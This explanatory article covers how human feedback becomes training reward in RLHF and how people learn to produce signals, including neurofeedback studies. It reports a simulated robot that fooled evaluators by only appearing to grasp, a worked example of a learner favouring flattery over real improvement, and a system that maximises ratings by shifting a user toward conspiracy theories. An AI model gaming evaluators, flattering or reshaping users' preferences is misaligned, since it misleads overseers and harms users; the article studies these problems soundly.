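# Human feedback signals that people learn to produce and AI systems can shape

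## What a feedback signal measures and how it can be learned

Training from human feedback covers methods in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from people's responses to its outputs. A person sees an output, such as a paragraph of text or a robot's movement, and responds to it. Software turns the response into a number, and the training procedure changes the system so that later outputs receive higher numbers. The response may be a star rating, a choice between two answers, a smile or, in experiments, a pattern of brain activity. A feedback signal is any such response that developers measure and use to train or correct a system. Developers usually collect it as a substitute for the person's evaluation, which is the person's own judgement of how good the output is and cannot be measured directly. The signal and the evaluation often agree, but they can differ because people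 change their responses when the responses have consequences, and because a system can find outputs that draw a good response without being good.

### How a response becomes a reward

Most of these methods build on reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The learner, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is simply a number. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and the goal, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, define it, is the policy with the highest expected total reward. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, write the total from time t onwards as

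G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ near 0 only the next reward counts; with γ near 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but a helpful answer or a backflip has no score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a way to learn a reward from a person's choices, using a simulated robot. The agent began by moving at random. Every so often, a person watched two short clips and picked the one closer to a backflip. The software then looked for the reward function that best explained the person's choices, and the agent trained against that function. The agent learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, and some 70 hours of simulated practice. For nearly all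 of that practice, the reward was a prediction of what the person would have chosen. DeepMind (2017), OpenAI's partner in the work, called the predicting network a "reward predictor", but it is now usually called a reward model.

A reward model can learn from comparisons by giving each output a number r. In the widely used Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50%, and if r(A) is 2 higher than r(B), it is about 88%. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the recorded choices, using no information about why people made them.

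Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this to language models. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three steps. Developers train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences to train a reward model, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Lambert calls preference data a "proxy signal", which developers use because nobody can write down people's preferences precisely enough to optimise for them. Models increasingly also learn from rewards that a program can check, but preference data remain central to safety training and personalisation, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

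Choices and ratings are explicit feedback, which a person gives deliberately. Implicit feedback comes from gestures, tone of voice or bodily signals. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes both as measurements that are then translated into a reward value for some piece of behaviour. A slider's number can serve as the reward unchanged, but translating a facial expression takes a statistical model. Poole and Lee, who class biological signals separately as intrinsic feedback, point out that such a model's misclassifications make the reward noisy. People may also give implicit feedback without knowing that anyone is treating their behaviour as an assessment, as *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) notes, but a signal given unintentionally is not necessarily candid.

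### Four parts of one number

A simple sum helps to keep the sources of a signal apart:

signal = evaluation + part produced on purpose + part induced by the output + noise

This is a working model and a crude one. The parts can interact, and nobody observes them singly.

Strategic feedback is the part of the signal that a person produces to bring about some effect, such as teaching or steering the system. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) contrast a naive user, who responds in whatever way is most enjoyable now, with a strategic user, who chooses responses to maximise enjoyment over all the rounds to come, given a belief about how the algorithm will react. The two behave alike when there is only one round.

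To see which kind real people resemble, they built a music player and ran an experiment with 750 participants, half of whom expected personalised recommendations at the end. After a warm-up, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes. Those who read that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. The experimenters controlled the actual recommendations, so the difference came from what people believed about the algorithm. The extra presses were not necessarily insincere, but a survey afterwards gave more direct evidence of strategic behaviour. Nearly half the participants reported adapting their behaviour on real platforms, and some said they ignore content they like to avoid getting too much of it later.

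People can learn to produce a signal without meaning to. In operant conditioning, a response becomes more or less frequent because of what follows it, as when a rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more. A trained response is a signal that has become more frequent because rewards followed it, whether or not the person knows. In *Escape and Avoidance Conditioning in Human Subjects*, Hefferline, Keenan and Harford (1959) studied a twitch of the left thumb too small to see. The experimenters played a loud hum over music that participants were listening to. Whenever the twitch showed on a meter, an experimenter pressed a key that silenced the hum for 15 seconds or, if it was already off, postponed its return for 15 seconds. Three participants thought the study was about noise and bodily tension. Their twitches became more frequent over an hour, yet afterwards all three believed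 they had not influenced the noise. Knowing about the twitch could interfere with learning it. Of three others who knew that a tiny thumb twitch controlled the hum, two made so many deliberate twitches that the small one had little chance to occur.

Hefferline's 1959 study provides weak evidence because its groups had only three participants each and half of the original 24 records were unusable. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a commentary from the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI), still considers the case for learning without awareness to be beyond reasonable doubt. It also reports that all the groups performed similarly, which is not what the 1959 paper reports. By contrast, *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, a 2022 study, found that participants did not learn from reward and punishment when they could not consciously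 perceive the stimuli. This is compatible with Hefferline's result because his participants heard the hum but did not notice their own twitch. Similarly, a user of an AI system can see what the system does next without noticing a drift in their own responses. Research on neurofeedback, in which people watch a live measure of their brain activity and learn to change it, has found such learning with brain signals too.

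The sum has no separate term for a trained response, because a trained response differs from the other parts in its history. It is easiest to count it with the part produced on purpose, which it may have replaced. For example, someone who once pressed "like" to get more of something may now press it out of habit.

An induced response is a signal caused by features of the output that have nothing to do with its quality. In an example from OpenAI's 2017 post, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The camera angle misled the evaluators, who were not steering anything and had not been trained to approve. The developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

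Ratings also contain noise. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When one person in that dataset had rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by 15 points or more on the 100-point scale about a fifth of the time. Such inconsistency does not always average out. In a second dataset, of harm ratings, the less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent ones did. This may be partly because random scores on a scale from 0 to 100 centre on 50, which pulls down the average for anything plainly dangerous.

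### The same 8, four ways

Suppose four users each ask a chatbot to plan a weekend trip, and each rates the answer 8 out of 10. The numbers below are invented.

| User | Evaluation | On purpose | Induced | Noise | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Ben | 5 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chloe | 5 | 0 | +3 | 0 | 8 |
| Dev | 9 | −2 | 0 | +1 | 8 |

Four ratings can appear in the training data as identical 8s even though the raters had different reasons for them. Ana gives an 8 because she thinks the plan is good. Ben thinks the plan is mediocre, but it is short, and he marks it up to encourage short answers. Chloe's plan is also mediocre, but she rates it higher because it opens with a compliment on her taste. Dev's plan is excellent, but he decides to give it a 7 because he fears getting only museum trips from now on, and then he selects 8 by mistake.

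Now suppose the system can improve Chloe's plan. Checking the museums' opening hours would raise her evaluation by 1 point, for a signal of 9. A warmer compliment would raise the induced part by 2, for a signal of 10. A learner that maximises the signal and can make only one of these changes adopts the compliment, because the reward is the sum of the parts and a point from any part counts equally. The learner therefore favours whichever points are easiest to gain. The harm comes when the parts compete like this. If the learner can make both changes, it will, and Chloe gets a plan that works along with some flattery.

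Training depends on how each part of a score varies from one output to the next. A user who adds 2 points to every score does no damage, because the ranking of outputs stays the same. Noise that is unrelated to the output averages out over many ratings. Ben's bonus for short answers and Chloe's for compliments don't average out, and if many users share them, more ratings only reinforce the reward model's estimate that people value brevity and compliments.

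### When the evaluation itself moves

The sum describes one response at one moment, so it can't show changed standards, meaning a lasting shift in the person's evaluation itself. After such a shift, the signal is sincere but differs from what it would have been otherwise. For example, Ana's 8 is entirely evaluation, and it still would be if a year of using the system had led her to expect less from a travel plan.

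*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the mathematics of reinforcement learning to cases where the reward for an action depends on the person's current cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. The second exposure therefore offsets the first, and each one after that adds to the total. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the policy that maximises the ratings Bob gives at each step is to keep exposing him, even though he reports every rating truthfully.

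Judging everything by the person's initial standards has the opposite problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the best policy by his initial standards is to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the system should do nothing. They add that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look welcome, so the equations alone cannot determine whether to use Bob's earlier or later standards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, relative to how they would have developed under some baseline. The baseline depends on context. For an educational system, it might be how those preferences would have developed with a human tutor.

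### What would count as a genuine evaluation

To separate a feedback signal into parts, we need to define what it should carry, which is the person's genuine evaluation of the output. This can be defined as the judgement they would make by their own standards if their response had no consequences and no reward had shaped it. The first condition excludes Ben's and Dev's adjustments, and the second excludes trained responses.

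Nearly every word of the definition can be disputed. The people fooled by the robot hand met both conditions and still approved of a failure, so the phrase "by their own standards" has to exclude their case, on the grounds that their standard was a real grasp and the output did not meet it. The definition also requires that no reward has shaped the response. Years of a teacher's praise do much to shape a musician's ear, yet few people would trust it less for that. The condition must therefore apply to the response and not to the standards behind it, but the two are hard to separate when one gradually turns into the other. Bob's case also raises the question of which standards count as his own.

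People may also have no underlying preference for feedback to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Metz and colleagues also acknowledge that a true reward function might not exist when the only guide is subjective and possibly inconsistent taste. That seems right for a greeting like "Hello", and in such cases the definition gives no answer. The definition works better for a travel plan that sends someone to a closed museum.

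Even when a person has a genuine evaluation, observing their behavior may not reveal it. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Observation to Intervention* that a user with a certain fixed bias can behave identically to an unbiased user in a different environment, no matter how long they are observed. Methods for separating evaluation from bias therefore tend to change the situation and check whether the response changes too.

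## Neurofeedback: learning to control a brain signal

Many people can learn to raise the activity of a chosen spot in their own brain once they can see or hear the signal, though they often cannot explain how they do it. Researchers began to study this kind of learning in the late 1950s, and they still disagree about what people learn and whether it helps patients.

### Single neurons and alpha waves

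Fetz (1969), in *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity*, gave monkeys a food pellet when a chosen neuron in the precentral cortex, a strip of the brain involved in movement, fired at a high rate. Usually a sound or visual display also tracked the firing rate. After several sessions, the monkeys could raise the rate of a newly isolated neuron by 50 to 500 percent. This is operant conditioning, as in Hefferline's thumb-twitch experiment, but of a neuron's firing instead of a twitch.

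A monkey given pellets when a neuron fires might earn them simply by moving its arm or becoming excited. To examine the role of movement, Fetz and Finocchio (1971), in *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity*, held the monkey's arm in a cast and rewarded bursts of firing both with and without suppression of the arm muscles. The neuron and particular muscles were consistently active together under several conditions, but the neuron could also fire without those muscles. In a later experiment with two monkeys, *Operant control of precentral neurons* (1980), the experimenters rewarded one neuron and recorded another on the opposite side of the brain. Both changed when the task began, but as the monkey gained control of the rewarded neuron, the other showed no significant change. General excitement would probably have affected both.

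Work with people started earlier. In *The First Communications About Operant Conditioning of the EEG*, Kamiya (2011) recalls becoming curious in 1958 about the alpha rhythm, a wave of about ten cycles per second in the electroencephalogram (EEG), the voltage recorded from the scalp. Alpha comes and goes while a person rests with closed eyes. He asked people to guess, at a signal, whether they were producing alpha, and told them whether they were right. They learned to tell, and he noticed that they could then also produce or suppress alpha on command. So he replaced the guessing with a tone that sounded for as long as alpha stayed above a threshold. Nearly everyone spent less time in alpha at first, and one participant complained that the device made people fail if they tried to succeed, but most people increased their time in alpha after about four sessions.

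Alpha might have risen only because people got used to the laboratory, so Kamiya asked a new group to alternate every five minutes between raising and lowering their alpha. Eight of the ten could do so. After 20 trials in each direction, they spent on average 53% of the time in alpha when raising it and 17% when lowering it.

That gap rules out a slow drift, but it doesn't show that people had learned both to raise and to lower alpha. In Orne and Wilson's *On the Nature of Alpha Feedback Training* (1978), 16 men who received feedback from a light went from about 2 seconds of alpha per minute to 8, but they produced far more when they rested in the dark between trials. Light suppresses alpha, so Orne and Wilson concluded that the men were learning to overcome its effect, probably by not attending to the light directly. When asked to reduce alpha, the men managed it on the first trial, so they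 had nothing to learn. Kamiya's participants listened to a tone with their eyes closed, so they had no light to overcome, but some of the difference between 53% and 17% may still reflect an ability they already had. Kamiya himself remarks that anyone who has been coached can lower alpha at once, without training.

### One trial, step by step

Modern systems follow much the same loop. *EEG-Neurofeedback as a Tool to Modulate Cognition and Behavior* (Enriquez-Geppert, Huster and Herrmann, 2017) divides it into five parts: recording brain activity, cleaning the recording, extracting the feature to be trained, presenting that feature in a form the learner can perceive, and the learner's attempt to change it.

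In *Trial-by-trial fMRI-neurofeedback dissociates fusiform and occipital contributions*, Peek, Koush and Vuilleumier (2026) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. Participants tried to make one of two neighbouring face-processing regions, the fusiform face area and the occipital face area, more active than the other. They trained one region on the first day and the other on the second.

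Each trial began with 20 seconds of silent counting, which provided a baseline. For the next 25.6 seconds the participant watched a thermometer and tried to raise its bar. The scanner took a new image every 0.8 seconds. Software corrected the image for head movement, filtered the signal from each region, averaged the three latest readings and calculated

change = (average of latest readings − median baseline) / median baseline

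Suppose the baseline is 1,000 in both regions, and the latest averages are 1,012 in the fusiform region and 1,004 in the occipital region. The changes are 1.2% and 0.4%. If the fusiform region is the target, the trained signal is the difference, 0.8 percentage points. Other experiments replace this arithmetic with a decoder, a statistical model that uses recorded brain activity to estimate, for example, whether the person saw an error.

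The software then scaled the difference to the participant's own range in that run. If the low end of the range was 0 and the high end 1.6, a difference of 0.8 put the bar halfway up. If the target region was less active than the other region, the bar stayed at the bottom. The rising bar and a score at the end of the trial served as the reward. Between the thermometer and the score, the participant took a short test in which a picture of a face or an animal slowly emerged from visual noise. The participant then tried again, 49 times per session, either keeping what had seemed to work or changing it.

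People have difficulty telling which thought raised the bar because the blood-oxygen response takes about six seconds to peak. Someone who imagines a friend's face and then a film scene may see the bar rise during the film scene because of the friend's face. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, known as credit assignment, whenever a reward arrives some time after the action that earned it.

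### Strategies, reinforcement and skill

The most intuitive account is that people deliberately try different thoughts, watch the display and keep the thoughts that help. Some of Kamiya's participants described something like this. They had discovered that visual imagery shortened the tone. But *Delineating implicit and explicit processes in neurofeedback learning* (Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans, 2020) points out that reported strategies vary widely from person to person, and cites one study in which they were not consistently related to success.

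Telling people what to think about does not reliably help either. *Mechanisms of brain self-regulation* (Sitaram, Sanchez-Corzo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which four groups trained a movement-planning region for two days. Only the group that received feedback alone, without money or instructions to imagine movement, improved significantly from the first day to the second. This evidence against instruction is weaker than it looks, because the group with the highest signal received money as well as feedback, and some groups may have learned quickly and levelled off on the first day.

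Another account is that people need no strategy, because reward strengthens whatever brain activity came just before it, whether or not the person has noticed a connection. This account is supported by the fact that animals learn without instructions. The closest human equivalent is a 2016 experiment in which participants heard positive or negative sounds and believed that the researchers were studying their reactions. Activity in two regions of their brains actually determined which sounds they heard, and that activity changed with training. Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans knew of no other human experiment in which participants had neither a goal nor any idea that they were receiving feedback.

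A third possibility is that learning neurofeedback is like learning to type or play tennis. *Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography* (Hiremath, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applies a classic account of skill to people who control a cursor or a robotic arm with brain activity. In this account, a learner first works out what to do, then how to do it, and finally does it with little attention. Consistent with this, some early users who moved a cursor by imagining that they were lifting weights later reported that they no longer needed the image. Experiments with monkeys also suggest a mixture of fast and slow learning. Sitaram and colleagues report that monkeys quickly learn to control a cursor with patterns of neural activity close to those their brains already produce, but typically take several days to learn unfamiliar patterns.

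The skill account helps reconcile the other two, because a person could start with a deliberate strategy and finish without one. In the terms used for ratings, strategic feedback would have become a trained response. Someone interviewed only at the end might truthfully report having no strategy, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that they never had one.

### Learning from prediction errors

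The idea that reward strengthens what preceded it has a mathematical form, which makes it easier to test. Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation*, start from the prediction error used in reinforcement learning,

δ = R + γV(next state) − V(current state)

where R is the next reward, V is the reward the learner predicts from a given state and γ is the discount factor. When the display changes continuously, they argue, its height stands for both the reward and the next prediction, so the error reduces to δ = R − V. In the standard learning rule, the learner then corrects the prediction by a fraction α of the error:

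new V = old V + αδ

Suppose a participant imagines a favourite meal, expects a display height of 2 out of 10, and corrects that expectation by half of the error after each attempt (α = 0.5). The table shows four attempts under real feedback, where imagining the meal always produces an 8, and under feedback unrelated to the participant's brain activity.

| Attempt | Real feedback | Expected | Error | Unrelated feedback | Expected | Error |
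|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | +6 | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | +3 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | +1.5 | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.25 | +0.75 | 2 | 6 | −4 |

With real feedback, the error halves each time, and the participant comes to favour thoughts of the meal over thoughts that are rewarded less. The errors stay large if the feedback is unrelated. The arithmetic is the same whether V is a conscious expectation or something the person has no access to, so evidence for this rule would not settle the question of awareness.

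Hellrung and colleagues looked for shrinking errors in people who were learning to raise activity in the dopaminergic midbrain, a small, deep brain region that helps signal reward prediction errors. They pooled data from two earlier experiments in which participants imagined rewards such as food or romance while a smiley face moved up and down. The smiley rose when midbrain activity rose for 42 people in the analysis, and when it fell for 17 others. Before and after training, everyone tried to raise the activity without feedback, and the improvement between these two runs measured how well the skill transferred.

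Average transfer was close to zero and did not differ significantly between real and inverted feedback. Support for the learning account comes instead from differences between individuals. Among people who received real feedback, those whose control improved more during training also transferred more (a correlation of 0.62), but this did not hold for inverted feedback. In the better learners, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control, also became less closely tied to the midbrain's moment-to-moment changes during training. Hellrung and colleagues treat those changes as prediction errors and interpret the weakening link as a sign of learning.

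That interpretation is plausible, but it depends on several assumptions. Nobody asked participants what they expected to see. The analysis instead used each midbrain reading as the prediction for the next one, about two seconds later. The prefrontal result is a correlation, and its statistical threshold was not adjusted for the many brain locations tested. The comparison group is also a problem because inverted feedback still follows a rule. A participant could in principle learn that rule, and the errors would then shrink as they do with real feedback.

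### How to find out what people know

Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans treat people as aware of something if they can report it or deliberately act on it. They separate three things a participant may know: that the display can be influenced, that brain activity influences it, and how to change it. In experiments described as "implicit", researchers often withhold only the third. In decoded neurofeedback, which rewards a fine-grained pattern of activity and can shift a person's preferences, participants usually know that their brain activity drives the display and try to raise it, but they do not know which pattern is rewarded. In other experiments, people try to uncover a hidden picture without knowing that their brain activity is uncovering it.

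Most researchers ask participants at the end what they knew. By then people may have forgotten what they did, have little incentive to describe it in full, or think it irrelevant. Kamiya's guessing task does not rely on memory in this way. A person who guesses "alpha" or "no alpha" better than chance must have some information about the signal, but may not be aware of it. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, can pick out objects they report not seeing.

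Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans therefore recommend asking for a guess and a confidence rating on each trial, a method they had not seen used in neurofeedback studies. Suppose a participant guesses 100 times whether the signal was high or low and gets 70 right. If confidence is higher on the correct guesses, the participant can probably tell when the signal is perceptible. If confidence is the same for right and wrong guesses, the information seems to guide the answers without the participant knowing it.

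The 2026 experiment on face regions by Peek and colleagues illustrates what an interview can miss. It gave real feedback to 22 people and sham feedback to 20. The sham group was "yoked", meaning that each member saw a recording of the thermometer from someone in the real group. Both groups saw the same kinds of rises and falls, but these depended on the viewer's own brain activity only in the real group. Over the seven runs of a session, the balance between the two regions shifted according to the day's target only with real feedback. The effect came mainly from the occipital region. When the fusiform region was the target, its gain over the occipital region was not significant.

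When people were asked afterwards what strategies they had used, they mentioned imagining familiar faces, recalling expressions or concentrating on facial features. These strategies did not differ systematically between the two target regions or between real and sham feedback. Peek and colleagues see this as consistent with learning outside awareness. They may be right, but the interviews can't establish it. The researchers had told everyone at the start that visualising faces could be a good strategy, so similar answers are to be expected. Two people who both report "imagining a friend" may also be doing different things. The finding still matters for attempts to detect a trained response by asking about it, because people whose brain activity had changed gave much the same answers as people whose activity had not.

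### Non-learners and artefacts

Many people never gain control. Hiremath and colleagues cite one study of brain-computer interfaces in which an estimated 15–30% of participants had not become proficient by the end. Short training may be part of the reason. Scharnowski, Veit and colleagues (2015), in *Manipulating motor performance and memory through real-time fMRI neurofeedback*, kept training their seven volunteers until each met a fixed standard, which took 12 to 22 runs over four to six days. Sitaram and colleagues suggest another explanation, using a simulated brain that learns by reducing uncertainty. The simulation found effective mental actions efficiently when it had an added layer for planning, but only by chance when it didn't. It is unknown whether people who fail to learn resemble the version without the planning layer.

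People can also appear to succeed without learning to control their brain activity. Eye movements and muscle tension produce voltages that may be misread as brain activity in EEG, and Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues warn that people may learn to move their eyes instead of changing their brain rhythms. In fMRI, breathing alters the blood-oxygen signal. In *Reinforcement and Punishment Shape the Learning Dynamics in fMRI Neurofeedback*, Klöbl, Michenthaler and colleagues (2020) excluded one of their 13 volunteers because the person moved in time with the task and reported concentrating on breathing. The volunteer was not necessarily cheating, since the only instruction was to make a face on the screen smile with any suitable mental strategy. A learner rewarded for what the display shows has no reason to change brain activity rather than breathing. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp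 an object exploited the same kind of gap between a measurement and its purpose.

Scharnowski and colleagues used two safeguards. They trained people to control the difference in activity between a movement region and a memory region, so that the effect of a deep breath on both would largely cancel out. They also required people to both raise and lower this difference on command, since becoming more alert might shift it one way but would hardly shift it both ways. These safeguards don't rule out every trick. For example, moving the fingers slightly could activate the movement region much more than the memory region.

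### Changing the signal and helping the patient

Clinicians have tried neurofeedback for epilepsy, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), depression, chronic pain and recovery from stroke. To show that it helps patients, researchers need evidence not only that people can learn to change a signal, but also that the change comes from the intended brain process, that this process influences the symptoms, and that the improvement lasts outside the laboratory.

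Even in healthy volunteers, controlling a signal does not guarantee the expected effect on behaviour. Scharnowski and colleagues predicted that raising activity in the memory region would improve memory for words, but regulating it interfered with memory. Raising activity in the movement region did shorten reaction times, as predicted. Peek and colleagues found no overall difference in performance on the picture test between the two training sessions, although activity in the trained regions was related to response speed on individual trials. Sitaram and colleagues report that patients' symptoms do not always improve when brain activity changes, and that improvements typically fade.

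Patients may also get better for reasons unrelated to the feedback. They spend hours with attentive staff and impressive equipment, practise concentrating and expect to benefit. A sham group is meant to have the same experience, except that the display doesn't depend on the patient's own brain. Suppose a symptom score improves by 10 points with real feedback, 8 with sham feedback and 2 with no treatment (again, invented numbers). Only 2 of the 10 points can be credited to the feedback itself, and another 6 to expectation and the rest of the experience. In sham-controlled trials, the advantage of real over sham feedback has often been small or absent, and critics attribute much of the benefit to expectation. Results for ADHD and stroke have been mixed. A patient may reasonably welcome an 8-point improvement whatever its cause, but it would not justify the cost of measuring the brain.

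Participants given sham feedback may notice that nothing they do affects the display and become frustrated or give up, which would make real feedback look better than it is. To keep the sham believable, Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues suggest letting the participant's own blinks interrupt the replay. They also point out that a sham can accidentally contain some real feedback if the display summarises a long period, such as 30 seconds. A sham participant who follows the instructions may raise the signal during the same blocks as the participant whose recording is replayed, and so be rewarded at roughly the right time.

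Equal improvement in both groups is also ambiguous. The patients may have learned to control the signal without benefiting from it, or they may never have learned to control it, in which case the trial did not test whether control helps. To tell which happened, researchers have to measure control as well as symptoms before and after training, preferably testing control without feedback. When Hellrung and colleagues measured control this way in healthy volunteers, the average gain in control was about zero.

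## Decoded neurofeedback that changed which faces people liked

*Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region Led to Opposite Emotional States* (Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues, 2016) describes a neurofeedback experiment that changed how much people said they liked faces, whereas most such experiments change a brain signal and perhaps a reaction time or a symptom. The researchers paid participants for producing a brain pattern that went with liking a face, or with disliking it, without telling them that the training had anything to do with liking. Afterwards, the participants' ratings of the faces had shifted to match the pattern they were paid to produce.

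### From 400 faces to a green disc

Thirty people took part in the main experiment. On the first day, each rated 400 photographs of faces on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers used each person's ratings to pick the 100 best-liked faces, the 100 least-liked and 40 neutral ones. They then drew two random sets of 15 from the neutral faces, only one of which would appear during the training.

On another day, 24 of the participants rated the 240 selected faces again in an fMRI scanner, which supplied the data for a decoder. The researchers built it from the cingulate cortex, a fold of tissue near the midline of the brain, because in a pilot with three people this region had given the best estimates of preference out of seven. The decoder was a weighted sum:

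estimated rating = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Each a is the activity of one voxel, a small cube of tissue in the scan, and each w is that voxel's weight. The constant b is the person's average rating. About 220 voxels per person received a weight. Suppose there were only two, with weights of +1 and −1, and b was 5. Activity of +1 in the first voxel and −1 in the second would give an estimate of 7, and the reverse would give 3, but the average activity would be zero in both cases. A person could therefore change the estimate without changing the region's average activity, as happened in the experiment.

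The training took three days. In each 20-second trial, one of the 15 faces appeared for half a second. For the next six seconds, participants tried to "somehow regulate" their brain activity to enlarge a green disc, which appeared after another six seconds. They got no advice on how to do this. They could earn a bonus of up to 3,000 yen a day, depending on the disc's average size. Participants completed about 160 trials a day and saw each face about 32 times over the three days.

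The 24 participants were in two groups of 12 with identical instructions. In the higher-preference group, the size of the disc was proportional to the estimated rating. In the lower-preference group, it was proportional to 11 minus the estimated rating, so lower ratings produced larger discs. An estimated rating of 7, for example, produced a disc of size 7 in the first group and 4 in the second. Six other people served as controls. They saw the same faces outside the scanner, along with discs of random size, while counting flickers in a dot.

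Twenty minutes after the last training session, participants rated the faces again. Ratings of the 15 trained faces rose in the higher-preference group and fell in the lower-preference group. They did not change significantly among the controls, and neither did ratings of the untrained neutral faces in any group.

### What the reversed rule and the untrained faces rule out

Apart from the reward for producing the "liking" pattern, three things could have raised ratings, but they applied equally to the lower-preference group, whose ratings fell. People often come to like things they have seen many times, the faces had appeared alongside money, and participants may have guessed that the researchers hoped for higher ratings. The two groups also earned about the same, and across all 24 people the size of the bonus was almost unrelated to the change in ratings (a correlation of 0.15).

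The untrained faces control for changes in the person or in how they use the scale. Someone who is tired of the experiment, or who now says 4 where they used to say 5, should rate every neutral face lower, including the 15 that never appeared in training. The comparison also controls for the slight statistical drift that occurs when people re-rate faces chosen for their middling scores. The researchers chose both sets in the same way, so both should drift alike.

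Neither feature rules out a deliberate strategy. A participant in the lower-preference group might have discovered that unpleasant thoughts enlarged the disc and kept thinking them. Since those thoughts came straight after a face, the participant could have come to associate the face with them and liked it less. Reward would still have changed what the participant liked, but through a more familiar process that the participant could have noticed.

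Shibata and colleagues also asked whether people whose brain patterns moved further changed their ratings more. They measured each person's shift as the average estimated rating during training minus b. The correlation between this shift and the change in ratings was 0.78. Part of that correlation arises because one group was high on both measures and the other was low on both. When the researchers reversed the sign of the lower-preference group's data, so that positive values meant change in the rewarded direction for everyone, the correlation was 0.57. With 24 people, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation is roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

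The correlation does not show which change came first, because someone who had come to dislike a face for any reason would presumably show the "disliking" pattern when it appeared. The causal case rests on the random assignment to opposite rules, which is good evidence that rewarding the pattern changed the ratings. The researchers' stronger conclusion, that patterns in the cingulate cortex are enough to determine preference, also requires that no change elsewhere in the brain caused the shift in ratings. They checked 37 other regions and found that activity there predicted the decoder's estimate much less well than activity in the cingulate cortex. This makes the stronger conclusion more plausible, but the check would miss a change elsewhere that did not rise and fall with the estimate.

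### Did the participants know?

In interviews straight after the final ratings, no participant came close to describing what the disc's size represented. The researchers then explained how they had calculated it and asked each person to guess which group they had been in. Neither group guessed better than chance.

In one respect this is a demanding test of whether participants were unaware of their group, because by then they knew both rules and had just rated the faces. Anyone who had spent three days thinking unpleasant thoughts to enlarge the disc should have been able to work out the answer. But with only 12 participants, at least 10 must guess correctly for the result to differ significantly from chance. If participants could really tell their group 70% of the time, the test would fail to detect it about three times in four.

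Asking a single question at the end also misses what participants could have reported during the experiment. Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans mention a study in which people rated the position of a cursor driven by their brain activity before seeing it. Participants could rate the disc in the same way. The evidence so far suggests that most participants knew they were supposed to learn something but not what it was.

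### Confidence that rose without accuracy

Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, applied the method to a judgement that, unlike a preference for a face, has a correct answer. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots, reported whether it was drifting left or right, and rated their confidence from 1 (a guess) to 4 (totally sure). The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about three-quarters of the time on the main trials. A decoder then used activity in four frontal and parietal regions to estimate the probability that the person was highly confident.

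Ten people spent two days enlarging a disc that grew with the "high confidence" pattern and two days enlarging one that grew with the "low confidence" pattern, at least a week apart. Half did the high-confidence training first. Confidence rose in nine of the ten people after high-confidence training and fell in seven of the ten after low-confidence training. Accuracy did not change, so the rise in confidence did not come from seeing the dots better.

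The upward effect is much better supported than the downward one. According to the researchers' model, a first week of high-confidence training raised confidence by 0.37 points on the four-point scale. The effect of low-confidence training was about a third as large, and either kind of training had only about a fifth as much effect in the second week as it would have had in the first. Cortese and colleagues scaled up the second-week results to compensate before testing the average changes, but the downward change still only just reached significance on a one-sided test (p = 0.047).

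The high-confidence training raised people's confidence mainly in their wrong answers, so their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. Anyone who gives more weight to feedback from confident raters would therefore give more weight to these raters' mistakes, even though the raters would be just as accurate as before.

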